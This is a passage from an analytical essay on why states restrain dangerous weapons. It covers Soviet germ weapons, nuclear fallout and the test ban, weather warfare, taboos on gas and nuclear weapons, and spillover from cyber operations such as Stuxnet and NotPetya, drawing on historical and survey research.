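In the late 1960s some Soviet defence officials agreed with the argument that prevailed in Washington. They considered the older germ programme ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. They lost to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the party leadership. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov saw military money as the quickest way to catch up. He supposedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll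 get full support". Genetic engineering, then new, raised hopes of germs better suited to war than those found in nature, so Soviet expectations for the weapons were rising just as American officials were dismissing them.

The two governments also made the decision differently. In Washington, the State Department, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser all had a say, and they outnumbered the Joint Chiefs. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left military matters largely to the defence ministry, and secrecy was so strict that few officials could have objected.

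Distrust strengthened the case for expansion. The security service told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing germ weapons. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories being converted to cancer research, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had invited journalists to watch it destroy its stocks, but could not prove that it had not moved the work to universities or private companies.

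After Nixon's announcement, a double agent run by the FBI and the Army told the Soviet Union that a secret American programme was continuing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. But in his 2014 paper, Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that the claim did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

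The danger of contagion may have influenced which weapons the Soviet Union would have used. Many of the former scientists believed that China was the intended target. Zilinskas reasons that a non-contagious disease would have made more sense there, because a contagious one could have spread to neighbouring countries. He thinks a contagious disease could have been more attractive against North America after a nuclear war. Soviet doctors had vaccinated almost the whole population against one such disease, which would have reduced the harm to the Soviet Union if it had spread back. These are conjectures, and Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Still, the conjectures suggest that a state may respond to the risk of spread by keeping its programme and choosing a more controllable weapon.

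Accidents did not end the programme either. In 1937 a researcher unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died. The government moved his institute to an island. In 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued for another thirteen years.

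Self-deterrence applies most directly to using a weapon, and a state can still build one it would be afraid to use. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that germ weapons are as likely to infect the attacker as the victim and that AI does not change this. Even if he is right, that risk did not keep the Soviet Union from making germ weapons, and it does not always prevent their use. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and a captured Japanese soldier later told American interrogators that a 1942 attack had killed more than 1,700 of Japan's own troops.

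The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden until one of its laboratory directors defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government about it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg finds that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that it existed and agreed to let foreign experts into the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled over the terms until the talks collapsed in 1996.

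From 1995, the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The administration of President George W. Bush rejected it in July 2001, and the negotiations ended without a protocol. Wampler reports that the administration doubted the protocol could detect cheating and feared it would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Many scientists and arms control analysts criticised the decision. Both sides could cite the Soviet case, which showed that the convention badly needed inspections but also that a government could easily hide weapons work inside civilian institutes that also did legitimate work.

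### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, fell on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

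Americans bore very little of this local harm, and the people who suffered most had no vote in the United States. But the finest debris rose high into the atmosphere and came down over much of the world. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting children's baby teeth to test them for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that levels had risen in children born as testing increased, so American parents could now see that some of the harm was reaching their own children.

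Scientists disagreed about how much the fallout mattered. The physicist Edward Teller argued that the risk to any one person was negligible. The chemist Linus Pauling replied that even a tiny risk, spread over the whole human population, would cause many deaths and birth defects. Both could be right. The United Nations later estimated that the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources.

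Concern about fallout was not enough to stop the tests while the rivalry was intense. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States returned to atmospheric testing the following April. Agreement came only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments. The three countries could not agree to ban all tests, partly because they disagreed about the number of inspections, so in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When President Kennedy presented the treaty to the public, he listed protection from fallout as one of its benefits, along with reducing tension, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race.

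The treaty permits underground tests as long as they do not send radioactive debris across the testing state's borders, so it limits fallout on other countries but not the weapons themselves. Governments could enforce it without inspectors because other countries can detect the debris from an atmospheric test.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked well as a health measure. France and China refused to sign, and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the average dose from fallout has dropped to less than a twentieth of its 1963 peak. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The US Joint Chiefs had supported it on condition that a vigorous underground testing programme continued, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Some supporters of disarmament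 later complained that by removing the harm people could see, the treaty had removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. That is plausible, although a complete ban was not achievable in 1963.

### Changing the weather

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircrews seeded clouds over parts of Southeast Asia, hoping to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Military analysts thought the seeding had increased rainfall in some areas, but nobody could be sure how much rain would have fallen without it. After journalists revealed the operation, US senators pressed for a treaty. In 1972 the American government renounced changing the climate as a method of war, even if it became possible.

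Brezhnev's government championed the resulting Environmental Modification Convention while it was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention. States signed the new agreement on 18 May 1977, and it entered into force on 5 October 1978. It prohibits the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects and cause destruction, damage or injury to another member state. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. The word "or" means that an operation has to meet only one of these tests.

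Mexico and other critics objected that the threshold would make smaller attacks on the environment seem acceptable. Supporters replied that without a threshold the convention would cover trivial acts, such as clearing fog from an airfield, which nobody could police. The threshold is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on the size of the effects, and a commander who seeds a cloud cannot know in advance how far they will spread or how long they will last. It is uncertain whether the convention would have prohibited the Vietnam operation. The area was large enough to count as widespread, but a government could argue that muddy roads are an obstacle rather than damage.

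The convention does not prohibit research or possession, and it protects only its members. Weather warfare has not become common since 1977, but this is weak evidence of the convention's influence, because no state is known to have had a weather weapon worth using.

### The importance of a substitute

In all three cases, governments gave up something they could do without. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, both superpowers could test underground, and weather modification had never proved its military value. This suggests that *B* in the inequality *sH* > *B* should be the technology's advantage over the next best option, not its full value. In the first example, a state went ahead because it would lose 5 and gain 10. If something safer would provide 6 of the 10, the risky technology would add only 4, less than the unchanged loss of 5, and the state would hold back.

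States did not always give up germ weapons when they had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, but it still ran a germ weapons programme because its military and scientific leaders expected genetic engineering to provide something that nuclear weapons could not.

Atmospheric tests and germ weapons also do their harm at different times. A test releases fallout even in peacetime, so a state's own citizens can object while the programme is under way. Germ weapons do most of their damage when they are used, and apart from accidents, a government can build them for decades without its public noticing. That secrecy also made it easier to cheat on a germ weapons ban. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from its debris, but it took a defector to expose the scale of the Soviet germ programme. Weather modification is hard to detect for another reason,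 since rain from a seeded cloud looks like any other rain.

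## Restraint through retaliation and taboo: gas and nuclear weapons

Gas can blow back on the soldiers who release it, but little of the harm reaches their own country. *sH* is therefore small for gas in the condition *sH* + *P* + *N* > *B*, and explanations of restraint have to rely on the other terms. States may fear retaliation (*P*), respect a norm (*N*) or doubt that the weapon is worth using (*B*). Writers often conflate fear of retaliation with respect for a norm, because a government that fears retaliation usually also condemns the weapon.

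### What the Geneva Protocol promised

In 1899, before anyone had a usable gas weapon, governments meeting at The Hague outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, Germany evaded the ban by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead of shells. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War, causing more than a million casualties, including over 100,000 deaths, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

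The Protocol of 1925 is barely a page long and bans only use. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it works as a contract. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", so a member could still use gas against a state that had not joined, against a colony or against rebels. It could also answer gas with gas. Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, stated this explicitly when they joined, so in effect they promised not to use gas first against one another.

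Such a promise suits states that will hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same, like those with a 15 per cent share in the earlier payoff model. The United States signed the Protocol, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it in the 1920s, and the country did not ratify it until 1975.

### Gas in the Second World War

When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first. Both expected a gas war and prepared for one. Yet neither used gas on the battlefield, although Germany used it to murder prisoners in its camps.

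The simplest explanation is deterrence by punishment. Each side could reply in kind and told the other that it would. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used it against China, but neither victim could reply in kind. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, also contrasts these victims with the Western powers, which the Axis states knew had gas.

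The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, think this explanation is incomplete. They list wars in which the stronger side did not use lethal gas even though its opponent had none, including the Korean War and France's wars in Indochina and Algeria. The United States also withheld gas from Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. They write that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind, but this is too strong for the early years of the Pacific war. In 1942 the British Army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because it feared that reprisals would lead Japan to use gas in India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the Allies still did not use gas.

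Fear of retaliation also does not explain why gas was special. Between the wars, governments had condemned gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. An enemy could retaliate for any of these, but restraint survived only for gas.

Price attributes the restraint to a norm that had set gas apart, largely by accident. The delegates of 1899 accepted the ban on gas shells because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, American and British chemical firms exaggerated the danger of gas to win protective tariffs, and military gas departments did the same to avoid closure. This frightened the public into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, an expert committee unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban. The resulting treaty never took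 effect, but its wording passed into the Geneva Protocol. Because of this stigma, armies did not make gas a standard weapon and were poorly prepared to use it in 1939.

The norm against gas was weaker outside Europe. Italy defended its war by calling Ethiopia "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Price takes this as a sign that Europeans applied the rule mainly to each other. But Ethiopia also had no gas to retaliate with, so the case fits the retaliation account equally well.

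*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii, which gives some idea of how strong the norm against gas was. Of these soldiers, 24 per cent favoured using gas on Japan first and 67 per cent only in retaliation. Most therefore took the position of the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had not ratified. This was restraint in the middle of a total war, but it fell well short of a taboo. Soldiers who had been through tear gas in basic training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

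Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, looks instead at military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. The British Army disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists. The Royal Air Force did not want gas to displace its explosives and incendiaries. German commanders planned fast armoured advances, and gas would have clogged their supply lines.

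Legro's best evidence is a series of incidents that could have started a gas war:

- In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, which killed and injured German soldiers. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. The army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided that there was too little evidence to act.
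- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the news and prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first.
- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

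Restraint did not hold for the bombing of cities. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain, whose air force had long believed in strategic bombing, replied by bombing Berlin, and the Blitz followed. Legro concludes that an accident leads to escalation when a military service already wants to use the weapon.

Some of Legro's evidence also fits the retaliation account. Halder kept quiet about Jaslo partly because he feared starting a gas war. Britain's behaviour in 1944 is harder to explain that way, since the chiefs of staff kept rejecting the evidence of Japanese gas attacks after the danger to India had passed. In a later essay, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), Legro accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces. He adds that many of Germany's newest agents were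 not ready for delivery when the war began, that raw materials were scarce and that the early conventional victories made gas seem unnecessary.

The military history essay *Collections* (2020) argues that states avoid chemical weapons because the weapons do not suit the way modern armies fight. However, Price and Tannenwald argue that military staffs have often judged gas useful, and that it would have helped at Dunkirk and on D-Day. Each view may be right about a different kind of army. A mobile force with good aircraft and artillery gains little from gas, while a weaker force fighting people without masks may gain a lot.

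Of the three accounts, fear of retaliation best explains who was gassed and who was spared. It explains much less well why commanders who might have seized on an accident hushed it up, and Legro's account is stronger on that point. The norm probably had most of its effect before the war, by keeping gas at the margins of military planning.

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used gas on a large scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. In 1987 the United Nations created a mechanism for investigating such attacks, legally based on the Geneva Protocol, but the attacks continued. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of the war. Even then it said it supported the general rule against gas and was defending its territory. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans in July 1988, "You are living on a civilized continent."

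Price and Tannenwald contrast this with earlier defences of gas. In the First World War, Germany had argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery, and in the 1920s an American senator called it more humane than bayonets. Iraq made no such claim. By then the norm was strong enough to change what a government would say in public, but it did not keep Iraq from using gas against an enemy that could not stop it.

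In August 2013, the first large chemical attack in about 25 years killed many civilians in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, Syria. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued that the reaction strengthened the norm against chemical weapons, since both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), Price also pointed out that the use of gas had prompted foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

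E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists the evidence against such optimism. The United States, Britain and France did not carry out the air strikes they had threatened, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and chemical attacks continued. Western governments did bomb Syrian targets after further attacks in 2017 and 2018. Denials show that a government expects some penalty for being caught, but not that it expects the penalty to outweigh its gains.

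### Mutual assured destruction

Since 1945 no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. The usual explanation is mutual assured destruction, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and that a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. The victim would have 100 left, and if defences stopped half of them, 50 would still reach the attacker's cities. If the attack destroyed 99 per cent, ten would be left and five would get through.

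No ordinary gain is worth nuclear retaliation, so a government that understands the likely damage does not attack. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither has to hurry to strike in a crisis. This is the stability that Schelling and Halperin wanted. The argument holds only if both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, and each side's leaders know that the other has them.

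Relying on retaliation can also make it dangerous for a state to defend its own cities. A state with good missile defences might hope to strike first and then stop the few warheads its rival had left. The rival would then build more missiles, or plan to fire them sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

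The threat of mutual destruction deters smaller attacks less well because it is harder to believe, as Schelling recognised in the case of Berlin. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Mutual destruction also cannot explain restraint when only one side could be destroyed. Price and Tannenwald point out that for about ten years after 1945 the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Indochina without using them. In 1991 it did not use them against Iraq, which had none.

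### The case for a nuclear taboo

Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed gradually, at first mostly in the United States. There was little sign of it in 1945. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo, causing more destruction than either atomic bomb, and most Americans supported the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many more bombs as were ready. President Truman was reluctant to use a third, and later kept the weapons under civilian control and sought an international agreement on atomic energy.

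President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to make small nuclear weapons as usable as any other weapon. But when they discussed how to end the Korean War in the spring of 1953, hostile public opinion worried them more than any material obstacle. In 1958, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, State Department officials who thought Dulles too keen on nuclear weapons gave him estimates of how many civilians they would kill. Price and Tannenwald think this may have cooled his enthusiasm. By 1991 a senior official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option against Iraq with the words "We just don't do things like that."

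In the strict sense, the United States had no nuclear taboo in 1953. Eisenhower and Dulles treated public disapproval as a drawback to be weighed, the *N* in the inequality, and looked for ways to reduce it. The 1991 remark sounds much more like a taboo. But by then the United States could do most of what it wanted with conventional weapons, including fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. It may therefore have given up very little by not using nuclear weapons.

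Price and Tannenwald reply that the United States developed such weapons partly because the norm had made nuclear ones unusable. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since good alternatives could be the effect of the norm or the real reason for restraint. They also concede that shortages of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness, allied opinion and luck all played a part. Other scholars describe a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. They argue that leaders hold back to avoid setting a precedent that others might follow, and could reconsider if the stakes were high enough.

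### What Americans tell pollsters

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) describes a survey experiment in which Americans chose between nuclear and conventional strikes on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Randomly assigned groups read versions of the story that differed in how likely each strike was to succeed. Respondents showed only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and their willingness to use them depended mainly on whether they would work better than conventional ones.

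*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a second experiment, from July 2015, which recreated the choice Truman faced. A representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. In one version a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, in another it would kill two million, and in a third conventional bombing would kill 100,000.

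War on the Rocks reports that respondents preferred either attack that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion. Almost half preferred the attack that killed two million. About 59 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear attack if the president had already ordered it, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. Sagan told Washington Monthly, for *Nuclear Testing*, that he found the result for two million deaths very disturbing, because it meant killing 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved.

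Approval is a weaker test than preference, since some people will support a president in wartime even if they would have chosen differently. But approval hardly changed when deaths rose twentyfold, which is hard to reconcile with a strong norm against killing civilians, let alone a taboo on nuclear weapons.

Governments have expected foreigners to be less forgiving of nuclear use than their own citizens. NSC 68, a major American strategy paper of 1950, predicted that a larger share of people in Western Europe than in the United States would have doubts about a nuclear war (quoted in Schwartz 2024). Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, cast doubt on this expectation. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use by another country, and support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapons than when their own country did. However, none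 of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no retaliation to fear.

The main reply is that presidents, not citizens, order nuclear strikes. A president would hear from allies and military advisers, would not know the death toll in advance and would have to live with the precedent. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), a review essay, calls the evidence from this research impressive but contested, and argues that the research's theoretical weaknesses make it a poor guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald had located the norm partly among top civilian leaders, whose views a public poll does not measure.

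But they had also said that the public held the norm. In their account of 1953, public opinion restrained two leaders who did not share it. If most Americans would now approve of a strike once it had happened, a leader like that would have less to fear. The surveys therefore cast little doubt on the claim that recent presidents have found nuclear use abhorrent, but more on the hope that voters would stop a president who did not.

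### Features of bans that lasted

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare more than a century of weapons bans. They find that states give up a weapon more readily when it seems horrible but has little military value, and that military value usually matters more than horror. States have outlawed gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Price and Tannenwald object that gas was often useful too. The disagreement narrows if value is again measured against the next best weapon, since high explosives could do most of what gas did, while nothing else can threaten a country as nuclear weapons can.

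Complete bans have also held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. "No gas" is easy to understand, whereas the Hague rules of 1907 prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, which left room for argument about almost every city. A limit should also be hard to break by mistake, as the accidental bombing of London in 1940 showed. The accident at Bari, though, suggests that armies can maintain restraint after a mistake if both want to. Detailed limits have worked between two countries in peacetime, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties.

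The most consistent finding is that states reciprocate. In James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Whether a rule was legally binding seems to have mattered much less. Germany broke the spirit of a treaty at Ypres, but in the same war it withdrew its sawback bayonets though no treaty required it.

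Price and Tannenwald think the norm against gas succeeded above all because it existed before modern chemical weapons did. Lamberth and Scharre agree that armies more easily give up something they do not yet rely on. But early rules may describe the wrong weapon, as the ban on gas shells did. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power, and it has held so far.

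A ban on all military AI looks hopeless by these standards. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialize, because AI has no clear boundary and many armed forces expect it to be decisive. They think limits on particular uses are more likely to succeed, as when earlier governments limited exploding bullets without restricting chemistry as a whole.

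## Cyber operations: spillover and what it has restrained

Malicious code is as hard to separate from civilian technology as AI is, and no treaty prohibits states from making it. Some of it spreads between machines as a disease spreads between people, so self-deterrence should apply to it too. Cyber operations offer many more cases to test this than germ or nuclear weapons do.

### How code gets past its target

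Spillover is harm that reaches people, systems or countries other than the intended target. In cyber operations it often comes from shared software. A weapons laboratory, a hospital and a shipping company may all run the same version of Windows, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one exists in all of them. Organisations also share services such as telephone networks and satellites, so an attack on a provider can cut off customers in countries outside the conflict.

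Some malicious programs, known as worms, copy themselves to other computers without anyone directing them. If each infected computer infects one more every hour, the number doubles hourly, and a single infection grows to about 131,000 in 17 hours. The worm slows as it runs out of vulnerable machines, and it dies out if each copy infects fewer than one other computer on average. But its designer cannot know in advance how many computers lack the latest security update, or how all their networks connect.

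Code can also do harm after an operation has ended, because other people can reuse it. Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself, code leaves the target with a copy to study. Thieves may also steal code from the agency that wrote it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. Two of the most damaging attacks on record, both in 2017, seem to have used those tools.

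### Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and Viasat

Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009. It varied their speed so that they slowly failed, and hid this from the engineers. Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, writes that the worm soon spread beyond Iran and ultimately infected more than 100,000 computers, including machines in India and Indonesia. But its designers had programmed it to check whether it had reached the right target. According to Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, it had destructive effects only on the centrifuges at Natanz.

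WannaCry, which governments attributed to North Korea, locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and demanded payment. It disrupted hospitals in Britain and caused billions of dollars in damage. It spread indiscriminately, but almost all the computers it infected were running Windows 7, and it had no effect on more up-to-date systems. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack.

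NotPetya appeared the following month. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread through the internal networks of multinational companies. It looked like another ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their files. Borghard and Lonergan put the total cost at about $10 billion, including $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The worm also hit companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz.

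On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces relied on the network, but so did households across Europe and a German manufacturer that monitored 5,800 wind turbines through it. The turbines kept running, but the manufacturer could no longer control them remotely. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia.

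| Attack | Design | Spread | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009 | Worm with checks on its target | More than 100,000 computers | Physical damage only at Natanz |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Worm with no choice of target | Hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide | Billions of dollars |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Worm released through Ukrainian software, with no checks | Companies in many countries, including Russia | About $10 billion |
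| Viasat, February 2022 | Attack on one network, not a worm | Tens of thousands of modems across Europe | Lost internet service and replacement modems |

Code can therefore spread widely without doing much damage, as Stuxnet did, and an attack can cross borders without spreading by itself, as the one on Viasat did. Designers have some control over both spread and damage. NotPetya's attackers either did not use that control or did not care who else they hit.

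Neither North Korea nor Russia had much to fear from its own worm. Few North Koreans have access to the internet, so WannaCry did far more harm in China, North Korea's closest partner, than at home. The share *s* in the earlier inequality was close to zero for North Korea. Russia is much better connected and did suffer some damage. Nobody has published a reliable figure for it, but even 5 per cent of $10 billion would be only $500 million, a loss that a government might accept to disrupt the economy of a country it was fighting.

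### The decision to leave Iraq's banks alone

The best-known case of restraint comes from the months before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies planned to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts, leaving him unable to pay his troops. *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare* (Markoff and Shanker, 2009) quotes a former Pentagon official as saying, "We knew we could pull it off." But the Bush administration never approved the attack. Officials worried that it would cause financial havoc across the Middle East and Europe, and perhaps in the United States.

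Other reports support the outline of this story. *Euro Banks Held Off U.S. Info Bombs* (2004) relays an Aviation Week article saying American planners had worried about parts of the European banking system, including its cash machines, because French companies had built much of Iraq's electronic infrastructure. Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) also says military planners backed off because the banking networks extended beyond Iraq. The detailed accounts rely on anonymous officials, who had some reason to present their government as capable and careful.

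In the same war, the administration approved an attack on Iraq's military and government communications that combined bombing, jamming and digital attacks. The attack temporarily disrupted telephone service in neighbouring countries that shared Iraq's mobile and satellite systems, and the administration considered that damage acceptable. In the late 1990s, American forces had accidentally disrupted the Intelsat satellite system for several days when they attacked a Serbian telecommunications network, but this did not stop them from attacking Iraq's networks.

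The two operations planned against Iraq are good evidence of self-deterrence. Preparing for the same war, the United States rejected the operation that might have hurt Americans and accepted the one whose side effects fell on Iraq's neighbours. However, the operations also differed in value. Cutting an army's communications helps an invading force immediately, while freezing a dictator's accounts matters less if his government is about to fall. The United States also had a substitute for the attack on the banks, as it had for germ weapons in 1969.

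An officer told Markoff and Shanker that such concerns had stopped a number of other proposed missions, and that "in some ways, we are self-deterred today". The officer cited both indirect effects that the military could not predict and the laws of war, which require an attack to be proportionate. Some of this restraint therefore came from law rather than from fear of harm to the United States.

Critics thought the military was being too careful. John Arquilla, a strategist at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that policymakers worried far more about accidental damage from code than from bombs, even though code disrupts things rather than destroying them. Herbert Lin of the National Research Council replied that unintended consequences were virtually certain. His colleague Mark Seiden gave the example of a hospital that shares a network with the agency under attack. Arquilla has a point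 about consistency, since a bomb can also hit a hospital. But a commander can usually estimate a bomb's blast radius, and nobody had a comparable estimate for a cyberattack on a bank.

### Reviews and safer designs

In October 2012 President Obama secretly issued rules that required officials to consider spillover before a cyberattack, according to a 2019 Cato Institute analysis by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen. Several agencies had to review each operation, weigh its benefits against its risks and ask whether a conventional operation would work better. The rules were meant to keep effects non-lethal and limited, and included a warning that an operation might affect partner countries or American citizens.

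President Trump loosened this system in August 2018, giving the military more freedom to start operations. Valeriano and Jensen thought the change made escalation more likely. The change also shows how little a domestic review binds a government, since a president can remove it without other countries' agreement. Still, no American operation since then is known to have caused damage on the scale of NotPetya, so caution did not depend on the 2012 rules alone.

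Fear of spillover can also lead a state to change an operation instead of dropping it. Stuxnet's target checks are the clearest example, and they recall the conjecture that Soviet planners would have chosen a non-contagious disease for use near their own borders. But the checks also helped the attackers keep the operation secret, since thousands of broken machines around the world would have exposed it sooner. Concern for either secrecy or bystanders would have led the attackers to write much the same code.

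### What changed after Stuxnet

Rovner and the computer scientist Tyler Moore asked whether aggressive cyber operations damage the internet as a whole. If they do, the United States would hurt itself by conducting them, because its economy depends on people trusting the network. Rovner and Moore looked at what happened after the discovery of Stuxnet and after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance.

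They found little lasting change. People kept going online in record numbers, and only a small minority seem to have cut back or censored themselves. Companies complained loudly but stayed online and spent more on security. India, where Stuxnet had infected computers, kept cooperating with the United States, as did Brazil, whose leaders were reportedly targets of American surveillance. China suspended some cooperation with the United States in 2014, but the two countries were quarrelling over much else at the time. Attacks did not become more frequent, more severe or longer. Rovner concludes that fear of widespread and lasting damage need not deter American officials.

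The conclusion is reasonable for operations like Stuxnet, but the evidence does not establish it for others. The data end in 2015 and 2016, before WannaCry and NotPetya, and Rovner allows that attacks that don't check their targets might do more harm. People may also keep using a network they distrust because they have no alternative. The study does weaken the idea that every aggressive operation harms the state behind it by undermining the internet. A government that accepts the finding has less reason to hold back, unless it expects direct damage to its own country.

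### Why cyber attacks seldom escalate

A state might also hold back because it expects the victim to retaliate and the conflict to grow. Valeriano and Jensen tested this against a dataset of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 (33 per cent) led to a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and rivals usually matched the severity of the original attack or stayed below it. About 15 per cent of the 272 operations tried to damage or destroy something, and the rest were espionage or harassment.

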